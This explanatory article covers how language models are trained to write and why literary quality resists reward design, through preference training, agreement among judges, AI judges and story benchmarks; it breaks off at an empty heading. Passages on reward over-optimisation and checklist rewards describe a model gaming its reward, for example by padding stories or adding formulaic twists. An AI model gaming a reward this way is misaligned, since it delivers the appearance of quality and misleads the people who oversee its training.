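# Why good long-form literature is hard to train into AI, and what expert feedback it would take

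## How language models learn to write, and what a reward for writing needs

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. AI companies train these programs on very large collections of writing, then train them further to be assistants that answer questions, write software and compose stories on request. Their prose is nearly always grammatical, but it is much less clear whether the same methods can produce a good novel, because training needs some measure of which output is better and readers have never agreed on one for literary merit. Length also makes training harder, because a novel runs to about 90,000 words and what is good about page 300 often depends on page 4.

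### Predicting the next word

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In the first phase of training, a program runs through real documents, compares the model's probabilities at each point with the token the author actually wrote, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have come out a little more probable. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

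P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Learning to predict text makes a model fluent with little further training. "The dogs were" is far more common in published prose than "the dogs was", so a model that predicts well must have learned agreement, along with idiom, register and how a page of dialogue usually goes. But the model has learned only which text is likely, so it will generally give a higher probability to a stock phrase that thousands of writers have used than to a phrase only one writer would have found.

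Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that text a model rates as highly probable can still be bad. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue short openings in several ways. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text became bland and then repetitive. For example, a news item about unicorns in the Andes ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they drew each token at random in proportion to its probability, the text became nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together create a real chance of picking a bad one. The probability of human prose lay between these two extremes and varied sharply from word to word. To fix both problems, they proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

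Models have improved a lot since then, but a smaller gap remains. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) reports that words in model-written text are on average 6.5% less surprising in context than words in human text, even though the models use longer and rarer words. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the same model to score a human author's continuation of a story and its own, and found significantly lower uncertainty in the model's continuation.

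How probable a piece of wording is turns out to be a poor measure of its quality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), annotators called some expressions creative although the wording was common, and in text from two open models, rarer wordings were more likely to make no sense in context.

Researchers disagree about whether next-word prediction is to blame. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) argues that it is, because the most likely next token may not begin the most likely passage, and models trained this way struggle with long-term planning. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) also describes the opposing view, which dates back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work, that predicting the next token captures language. The product formula supports this view in one respect. Because the formula is exact, a perfect predictor would write great novels as often as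 they appear in its training text. It would also write bad novels, much more often, unless something steered it away from them.

### Training on judges' choices

The steering happens in post-training, the name for all training after a model has learned to predict text. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a recipe that later assistants built on. Contractors, about 40 of them, first wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned the model GPT-3 on these, meaning that it continued the training on this chosen set of texts. Preference training followed:

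1. The model produces several answers to one prompt, between four and nine in this case.
2. A contractor ranks them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. The team fits a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, so that winners tend to score above losers.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards whatever scores high. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

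Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The terms rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so judges should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of three points gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

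The formula uses only the gap between scores, so it can rate a divisive story the same as a forgettable one. If half the judges love a story and half hate it, it wins 50% of its votes against a given rival, as an inoffensive, forgettable story might. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a related complaint in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He says companies tune for the average user, and that averaging suppresses quirks.

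Preference training worked very well for general assistance. Contractors preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The prompts also included requests for stories. One illustrative prompt asks for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The same contractors ranked stories like this as well as summaries and factual answers.

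### A factual question and a short story

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, and the outcome of that check can serve as the reward. Developers call this a verifiable reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) defines it as +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 if it is not. For software, a set of tests replaces the known answer. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls tasks without such a check "fuzzy" and uses short stories as one of its two test cases.

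Compare the question "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?" with the request "Write a story of 1,500 words about two brothers selling their father's boat."

| | The Berlin Wall | The brothers' boat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1989 | None |
| Good answers | One, in a few wordings | No known limit, and two good ones may share nothing except the boat |
| Checking parts separately | Yes; a longer question splits into single facts | Word count, brothers and boat, yes; whether the ending works depends on everything before it |
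| Agreement among judges | Near total | Often low |
| Time to judge | An instant, for a program | A full reading by someone who can read between the lines |

The third row leaves some room for automation. *RLMR* (2025) describes a system that uses two models. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled examples scores the writing. A second model turns the stated demands of each request into a checklist and passes the text only if it meets all of them. The checklist can confirm that there are two brothers, but the reward model still has to judge whether the reader should care about them.

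*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the remainder can be put into words. One model labels texts by some criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels and must state the criterion. The researchers then apply the stated criterion to new texts and measure how closely the resulting labels match those from the original. They tested 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour and creative writing, on 14 models of different sizes. The models could already convey 321 criteria, mostly local patterns in a text. Results for another 884 were still improving as models grew, and many of these concerned whole-text structure, such as the coherence of a story's invented world. Results for the other 65 levelled off, and these tended to concern who is writing and for whom, such as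 "comic voice". The method uses no human labels, so two models could in principle score well by agreeing on a wrong rule.

The fourth row requires a measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges reach the same verdict, usually corrected for chance. Suppose two editors each accept 50 of 100 stories and give the same verdict on 60. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches. The editors had 10 more than that, out of a possible 50 more, so Cohen's kappa, the usual coefficient, is 0.2. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

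*ICLE++* (2026) reports agreement of 0.755 on the overall quality of student essays, where raters had defined traits to score. Agreement on creative writing tends to be far lower. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 creative responses, and their agreement was 0.23 on craft, 0.20 on structure and 0.04 on originality, the last of which is close to chance. *CreativityPrism* (2025) treated the correctness of mathematics as objective and reported no agreement figure for it, but dropped story-writing questions from a human check because the annotators found them too subjective.

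*RAVEL* (2026) is a serious counterexample. It reports a kappa of 0.71 among 36 annotators hired for their expertise in writing, most of them from the humanities and social sciences. Each annotator scored nine models' responses to the same instruction, and large differences between those models may have made agreement easier. These studies also don't all use the same kind of agreement coefficient. Even so, the result shows that judges of writing can agree.

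*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) had to teach its annotators the relevant literary theory before they could label characters, and stopped at 100 stories because the work was slow and expensive. Novels multiply the time and expense, which is a large part of why developers look for substitutes for expert readers.

### Substitutes for the reader

The cheapest substitute is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model given a text and an instruction such as "Rate this story from 1 to 5 for originality". A rubric makes the instruction more explicit by listing criteria, often with points. For a story about brothers and a sale, it might give two points if the brothers want different things from the sale and three if the ending follows from something one of them did. Someone still has to decide that these are the right criteria and that the ending should count for more.

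AI judges agree with one another moderately well. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five of them scored the same 950 creative responses, and their agreement was 0.59 on quality and 0.39 on how varied a set of ten responses was. Their agreement with people is what matters, however, and the evidence on that is mixed. The automated scores in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* followed the raters' average fairly closely on craft (a correlation of 0.62) and less closely on originality (0.44). In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the leading general-purpose models of the time did little better than chance at matching 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts.

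Any substitute brings the danger of over-optimisation. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, and past some point the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. If the judges behind a reward model happened to favour longer stories, for instance, the model in training will discover padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human votes were too expensive for the purpose, so they let one large reward model play the "gold" judge, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against the small ones. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best, the curve fitted

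R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 the reward models learned next to nothing.

The gold judge in that experiment was a program with one fixed taste, so it was more consistent than real readers would have been. The same rise and fall occurs with stories. When Ye and Benton trained a small model on 1,000-word stories, using its own grades as the reward, scores from a stronger AI model standing in for a human expert began to fall within a few hundred steps.

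### Fluency, consistency and literary quality

"Good writing" covers three qualities that people often confuse. Fluency means grammatical, locally coherent prose that reads smoothly. Consistency over length means that the text does not contradict itself unless the author intends it to, for example by bringing back a character in chapter 20 who died in chapter 2. Literary quality is what skilled readers value beyond correctness, such as voice, originality, subtext and structure, though people disagree about how to define it. An instruction manual can be fluent and consistent for 400 pages without having literary quality, while a novel may succeed because its narrator has broken grammar and a bad memory.

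Judges find some of these demands harder to assess than others. In *Narrative-UFET* (2026), pairs of annotators rated two sets of short model-written narratives. Their agreement on the two sets was 0.80 and 0.84 for grammar, 0.89 and 0.78 for consistency, and 0.74 and 0.45 for creativity. The annotators gave high marks to nearly everything, and the team chose a coefficient suited to such lopsided scores, so agreement looks higher here than in the kappas above. Models learn fluency from next-word prediction. Consistency can in principle be checked by comparing facts within the text, though a novel contains a lot of them, but nobody can yet specify a reward for literary quality.

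### Whether enough judgements would teach taste

There is still a good argument that taste can be learned. Individual readers' judgments are noisy, but the noise averages out over many readers, and the Bradley-Terry formula is designed to recover a shared ranking from judges who contradict one another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that noisy choices support the same pattern of improvement as clean ones. On this view, low agreement between readers, such as a kappa of 0.2, is a reason to collect more votes.

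*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that three annotators judging story texts had pairwise agreement of only about 0.22, yet each matched the majority verdict 75–87% of the time. The authors interpret this as a coherent pooled signal. The percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. If all three tossed coins, each would still match the majority 75% of the time. The result for the team's automated system is more persuasive, because it had no vote and still matched the majority in 83% of cases.

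Expert judgements seem to help more. Chakrabarty and his co-authors trained reward models on only 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from professional editors' corrections, and reached 74% on the benchmark where general-purpose models had scored near chance. Nine experienced writers then agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the gap between its scores was clear. Lambert attributes the weakness of AI prose to training habits and markets. In his Interconnects essay, he doubts that any company will give up mathematics and coding skill for slightly better sentences. He does not expect models to come close to the best human writers within a few years, but he sees no fundamental barrier.

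It is difficult to say how many judgements would be enough. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million improves the gain by about 40%. More votes also cannot make a reward better than the judgement of the people who cast them. *Aligning Autoresearch* points out that the preferences of non-experts cannot certify expert quality. It may also not be possible to convey some shared tastes to models in words. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of their 65 stubborn criteria, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those 37.

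This evidence also comes from short texts. The paragraphs behind the 74% result were 150 to 400 words long, and the longest stories in Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark were about 3,000 words, or about a thirtieth of the length of a novel.

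## Asking professional writers fourteen questions about a story

Skilled readers may agree more often when they answer narrow questions, such as whether an ending feels earned, than when they grade a whole story. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues tested this idea with fourteen yes-or-no questions, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which they drew up with the help of professional writers. Other professionals then answered the questions about short stories, some by well-known authors and some by language models.

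### Where the questions came from

The name comes from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance published in 1966. Those tests ask people, for example, to think of unusual uses for an object. Graders score the answers for fluency (the number of meaningful ideas), flexibility (the number of different kinds), originality (how unusual they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are). The tests measure creative thinking as it happens. Nobody can observe the thinking behind a story written years ago, so Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the four headings to the finished text.

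Eight writers supplied the criteria: three university teachers of writing, three students on master's programmes in fiction, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. Each spent 20 minutes writing down up to five measures for each heading, then read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and revised the list. They produced 126 measures in total, which three of the researchers sorted into fourteen groups. From each group, the team kept the most fully worded measure and, where necessary, used GPT-4 to turn it into a yes-or-no question.

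Four of the questions give an idea of the range:

- **Narrative ending (fluency):** does the end feel natural and earned, or does the story just stop?
- **Structural flexibility:** are the story's turns both surprising and appropriate?
- **Originality in thought:** is the story free of clichés?
- **Rhetorical complexity (elaboration):** is there a subtext beneath the surface meaning? The researchers' example is Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it.

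The five "Fluency" questions cover pacing, endings, coherence, figurative language and the balance between scene and summary. This differs from the usual sense of fluency as grammatical smoothness, and from Torrance's use of it as a count of ideas. The eight writers had unequal influence. One lecturer contributed to at least ten of the fourteen groups and was the only source for the question about endings.

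### Twelve stories from The New Yorker

The twelve professional stories came from *The New Yorker*, were between 1,000 and 2,400 words long, and were by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from that sentence. Each set of four stories shared a plot, so judges could concentrate on how each writer had handled it. The models' drafts were usually 20–50% too short, so the researchers had the models expand them repeatedly, up to 20 times, until each was within 200 words of the original.

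Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of writing, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees. Three experts judged each set of four stories, which they read in random order without the authors' names. They gave 2,016 answers, each with a short reason. The table shows how often each kind of story passed and how much the experts agreed, measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of the kappa coefficient for more than two judges.

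| Heading | Test | New Yorker | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherence | 92% | 22% | 33% | 56% | 0.27 |
| | Pacing | 94% | 8% | 53% | 61% | 0.39 |
| | Scene and summary | 92% | 8% | 50% | 58% | 0.27 |
| | Literary devices | 89% | 6% | 36% | 14% | 0.37 |
| | Ending | 92% | 8% | 19% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Inner and outer life | 92% | 17% | 19% | 36% | 0.32 |
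| | Perspective and voice | 72% | 8% | 17% | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Turns in the story | 89% | 11% | 19% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Originality | Form | 64% | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0.41 |
| | Thought (clichés) | 92% | 3% | 44% | 19% | 0.40 |
| | Theme and content | 75% | 0% | 19% | 11% | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | Setting | 94% | 17% | 42% | 58% | 0.33 |
| | Characters | 61% | 8% | 17% | 17% | 0.31 |
| | Subtext | 89% | 3% | 11% | 6% | 0.66 |
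| All | | 85% | 9% | 28% | 30% | 0.41 |

The New Yorker stories passed 11.9 of the 14 tests on average, Claude 1.3's about four and GPT-3.5's about one. The gap was widest on subtext. One expert complained that characters in the machine stories explained their feelings to each other in dialogue that served only to inform the reader. Others noticed that the endings shifted from the characters to their legacy and the wider world.

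Part of this gap may come from the design. The New Yorker sets a very high standard, and the study included no stories by amateurs. The experts' complaints about repetition and overlong endings are what one would expect from padding, so repeated expansion may also have damaged the machine stories. The study also tested models from 2023. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a fiction-writing app at Google DeepMind, notes that the apparent creative skill of models has improved with newer releases.

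### What agreement between experts establishes

Chakrabarty and colleagues got the idea of relying on experts from the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. In a typical study, the judges look over all the works and then rate them alone, without being given criteria. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that judges may not know why they find one work more creative than another, and that the method doesn't require them to. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries) presents the lack of criteria as a way to avoid the debate over what makes a product creative.

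Unlike Amabile's method, the fourteen tests give judges explicit questions, each with a written explanation. Judges still agreed only moderately on single tests, at 0.41 on average. They agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so the researchers recommend giving all fourteen as a set. But some stories passed nearly every test and many passed almost none, so judges could agree well on the totals just by telling those two groups apart. Judges would find it harder to agree on the order of twelve good stories, and a model that already writes competently would need judgements of that kind to improve.

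High agreement shows that the judges share a standard and can apply it independently, which gives a reward model fitted to their verdicts something consistent to learn. Agreement can't show that the standard is good, because readers who went through similar writing programmes may have learned the same preferences. A story that divides a panel may be confused, or half the panel may not yet have learned to appreciate its approach, and the technique doesn't distinguish the two cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn against treating maximum agreement as the goal of research on creativity.

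### Sixty models, sixty people and three kinds of judge

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), a study of much shorter stories, shows how much the choice of judges matters. The researchers asked 60 people in Britain and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. The people were ordinary adults, so their stories set a much lower standard than those in The New Yorker. After removing stories that were too short or too long, the researchers had 431.

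Three groups then rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, a looser standard than Chakrabarty and colleagues used.

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
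| 3 AI judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, while the non-experts preferred the machine stories by about 1.2 points and the AI judges preferred them by 1.85. Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for textual features that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher marks to stories that differed more in meaning from others written on the same three words. Non-experts and AI judges gave those stories lower marks and favored stories that used more distinct words. The machine stories were longer and had more complex sentences, but they resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

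The experts' training may not be the only reason for the split. Each expert read all 431 stories, which made repetition easier to notice. The non-experts gave five ratings to each of 273 stories, an average of about fourteen stories per person. A reader may enjoy one story set in the heart of a bustling city and recognize the formula only by the twentieth. Either way, the split matters for training AI on readers' votes, because someone who compares two stories at a time will rarely see what the experts saw.

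The study also illustrates that close agreement among judges isn't enough to make them a good panel. The AI judges agreed with one another on creativity and the related ratings (coefficients of 0.86 to 0.94) more closely than either human group did, but their preferences were opposite to the experts'.

### AI judges on the fourteen tests

Chakrabarty and colleagues had already tried to replace their experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. For each test, the model first listed the relevant elements of the story, such as details that appeal to each of the five senses, and then answered yes or no. On average, all three models agreed with the majority of the experts about as often as chance would predict. GPT-4 had the highest average kappa, 0.035, where zero means chance agreement. It also had the highest kappa on any single test, 0.31 for spotting clichés. On subtext, where the experts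 agreed with one another most, no model scored above 0.02.

More recent studies still find a wide gap between AI judges and human readers. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings for 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. The raters gave the two sets similar marks for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine stories. An AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every machine story a 5. Even among the human stories, its marks for surprise had almost no correlation with the readers' marks (a rank correlation of 0.01).

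AI judges can also be too harsh. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), an AI judge had to identify creative plots by rating them highly for both logic and originality. It identified 3 out of 150. So correcting only for a general tendency to flatter would not make these judges reliable.

Comparing texts may work better than grading them one at a time. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) adapted the fourteen tests by giving the judge a reference story to compare each text with. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) reports that this method reached an accuracy of up to 0.75 on pairs of stories, where guessing would give about 0.5.

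### A reviewer trained by other AI reviewers

Liu and colleagues wanted small models that could write a full review under all fourteen headings. Training them takes a lot of graded stories, and one expert's reading of one short story had cost Chakrabarty and colleagues about $20. At that rate, a single reading of each of the 263,911 stories in the new dataset would have cost more than $5 million. Liu and colleagues used AI models for every step instead:

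1. They began with a public collection of prompts and human stories. Many of the stories were too short, so Google's Gemma 3 wrote new ones from the same prompts, with the human versions as references. The final stories run to between 4,000 and 8,000 words.
2. Three AI reviewers scored every story on each test, now on a scale from 1 to 10. One of them gave a 10 in 93% of cases, and the team dropped it. The other two agreed only weakly with each other (a coefficient of 0.21).
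3. A fourth model merged the two remaining reviewers' comments into one report.
4. A fifth model checked 700 of the merged comments and judged 73% of them faithful to the story. The figures for the two reviewers' own comments were 91% and 83%, so merging had introduced errors.

The team then trained two versions of each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One version learned to write the report directly. The other learned to write out its reasoning first, using the two reviewers' raw comments as examples. Intermediate steps often help models with complex problems, so one might have expected the second version to do better.

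The reasoning versions did worse, mainly because they often failed to finish. The direct versions completed all fourteen parts of the report for nearly every story, while the reasoning versions did so for only 86–91% of stories. In 89% of the failures, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same sort of observation hundreds of times without reaching the report. About 96% of the loops began in three tests, all of which require a list. The worst was pacing, where the model has to list the scenes that speed up or slow down time.

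The models had not copied this repetition from their training data, since only 4 of 237,271 examples were as repetitive as a typical failure. The loops seem to have reinforced themselves, because a sentence becomes more probable each time a model repeats it. Liu and colleagues looked at the point in each cycle where the next token was least certain. The probability of the model's first choice there rose from 0.39 in early rounds to 0.92 in later ones, so the loop became less and less likely to end. Choosing tokens more randomly cut the share of looping stories from 14.5% to 4.5% in a trial of 200, but the scores then matched the AI reviewers' slightly less well.

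When the reasoning-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did finish, its scores matched the AI reviewers' more closely with reasoning switched on than with it switched off. But this measures how well a small model imitates larger ones. No human reader graded a story or a review at any stage, and given how much AI judges have disagreed with experts on these same tests, a model that matched the AI reviewers perfectly might still judge stories poorly.

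### Whether a checklist rewards convention

Many writers would object to a checklist because it turns the habits of one kind of fiction into rules for all of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede much of this. Their panel came mostly from literary fiction, and they say that the tests may carry a Western bias. A story told by a single voice could score badly on the question about diverse perspectives. So could a play in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht, who deliberately denied audiences a satisfying resolution, on the question about endings. A skilful retelling that keeps strictly to the pattern of a myth might score lower than it deserves on the question about form. Some of the writers who advised Mirowski and colleagues on their app similarly rejected the idea of story structures that suit every culture.

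The tests leave room for unconventional stories because no single test is compulsory. A story's score is the number of tests it passes, and even the New Yorker stories failed about two each. A monologue by one obsessive narrator, told almost entirely in summary and breaking off in mid-thought, might fail the tests on perspective, scene and summary, the balance of inner and outer life, and the ending. It would still pass the other ten, more than twice Claude 1.3's average. Three of the tests directly reward originality, and words like "appropriate" and "earned" let the expert decide that a strange choice works.

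This is a good defence of the test as a way for experts to compare stories. However, two of the ten experts pointed out that no question covers consistency of voice and diction, so a story whose main strength is its voice gets no direct credit for it. Each question also counts equally, unlike the items on the point-scored checklists that experts write for professional work.

The defence is weaker if the number of passes becomes a reward. A human author can give up four passes for the sake of the monologue, but giving up any would lower a model's reward in training. The model would score higher by adding a second viewpoint, a twist and a paragraph of smells to every story. An expert would notice that the twist was not appropriate and answer no. The AI judges from 2023 matched the experts' verdicts on the turns in a story no better than chance, and a judge like them would probably let the twist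 pass.

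## Using readers' votes to teach a model which story is better

Chakrabarty and colleagues had to pay experts to judge stories, but readers on the internet do it for free. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers, people post ideas for stories, others reply with stories, and readers click an arrow to "upvote" the ones they like. The forum has collected more than a million stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into training data for reward models. Most of the work was separating readers' opinion of a story from everything else affecting its vote count.

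### From upvotes to pairs

A reply that appears an hour after the prompt has longer to collect votes than one that appears the next day. Counts of three or four votes are mostly noise, and longer stories tend to win. The team, at Stanford University, dealt with these problems in four steps:

1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, along with those under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).
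2. They paired stories written for the same prompt and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the later one, so that it had won despite having less time to collect them.
4. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs. The team sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one.

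This left 43,827 pairs for training, nearly all from 2014 to 2022, and 2,480 pairs for testing, all from 2023 or later. The test stories average 550 words.

Fein and colleagues tested whether the filters mattered by training the same small model on less strictly filtered data. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, it picked the winner in 65% of test pairs. With 1.03 million pairs and the time rule but no balancing of lengths, it reached 70% and usually chose the longer story. Both versions did worse than the model trained on the fully filtered set, which was much smaller. However, the test pairs had gone through the same filters as that set, which gives it some advantage.

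The time rule also means that the better story in every training and test pair is the later one. If later replies differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to merit, perhaps because their writers had read the earlier replies, a reward model could score well on the test by learning to recognise which reply came later.

### Predicting the vote

The researchers tested ten general-purpose models as judges without training them on the votes. They tried several sets of instructions, in some cases asking outright which story would get more upvotes, and used the set that worked best for each family of models. They also showed each pair in both orders, because AI judges often favour the story in a particular position. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the voters 73% of the time. Other leading models agreed about 70% of the time, and the smallest open ones 58–60%.

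Trained reward models did better. A model with 8 billion parameters, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, reached 78%, as did a model trained to answer with just the letter of the better story. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, reached only 72%, even though it was trained on reasons written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

The researchers read 50 pairs themselves to see what readers had rewarded. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, as in a tale about a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, and one had so many characters that the team lost track. Few lost because of bad grammar. So the votes reflect what pleases readers of a 550-word story on a forum, not just correctness. The researchers add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and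 educated, and that people upvote partly for social reasons.

A harder test used stories from outside Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They preferred the story the reward model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

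The effect is real but small. In the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of 57 to 41 correspond to a gap of about a third of a point, even though the stories compared were the top and bottom of 64. Stories from one model on one prompt may be so similar that readers had little reason to prefer one over another. Some of what the reward model had learned, such as signs of a late reply, may apply only to people writing on Reddit.

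### Pairs without obvious errors

Voters and reward models can both prefer one text to another for reasons that have little to do with taste. Reward models score up to 95% on RewardBench, a standard test, but they can do well there by spotting mistakes, because often one answer in a pair contains a factual error, is unsafe or ignores the instructions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility with a test called WritingPreferenceBench. They also avoided upvotes, which in their view mix preference with popularity and timing.

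Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request in a set covering 51 kinds of writing, from poems and martial-arts fiction to CVs and product manuals. An automated check removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Eleven annotators, who had passed an exam in criticising creative texts and then trained for eight hours, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair of answers went into the test if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, their scores differed by at least a point and their lengths were not too far apart. The test has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

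Once the errors were gone, standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time, and 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's summary contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models and concludes that judging taste may require written reasoning. The results for individual models support that conclusion much less strongly.

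| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

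The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The three generative models, all from the same family, average about 65% across both languages. In English, the second-best of them did no better than the standard RM-Mistral-7B. The two smaller ones both write out their reasons, but their scores differ by 25 points, so most of the winner's lead probably comes from something else, such as the model it started from. Reasoning didn't help the AI judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 48.1% in English.

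The low figure is more reliable, though it has problems too. It includes scores from AceMath, which was built to judge mathematics. AceMath's English results match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both models' English scores raises the average for standard models only to about 55%.

Ying and colleagues also emphasize how unstable the models were, with scores on Chinese poetry ranging from 18% to about 90%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test used only about 11 pairs, so 18% would mean two right answers. The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer (962 and 792). A bias towards longer texts could therefore have helped a model here, whereas Fein and colleagues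 had balanced it out.

AI judges agreed with people far more often on LitBench than on this test. The removal of errors can't fully explain the gap, since few of the losing stories on Reddit had lost because of bad grammar. The Reddit pairs came from human writers, who differ from one another more than language models do. The standard reward models in the table were built for general assistance or, in AceMath's case, mathematics, and the LitBench models were not among those tested. The 52.7% is therefore evidence only about reward models that weren't built to judge stories, and it doesn't show how much a model could learn from a large set of readers' votes.

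### Longer stories and a shortcut

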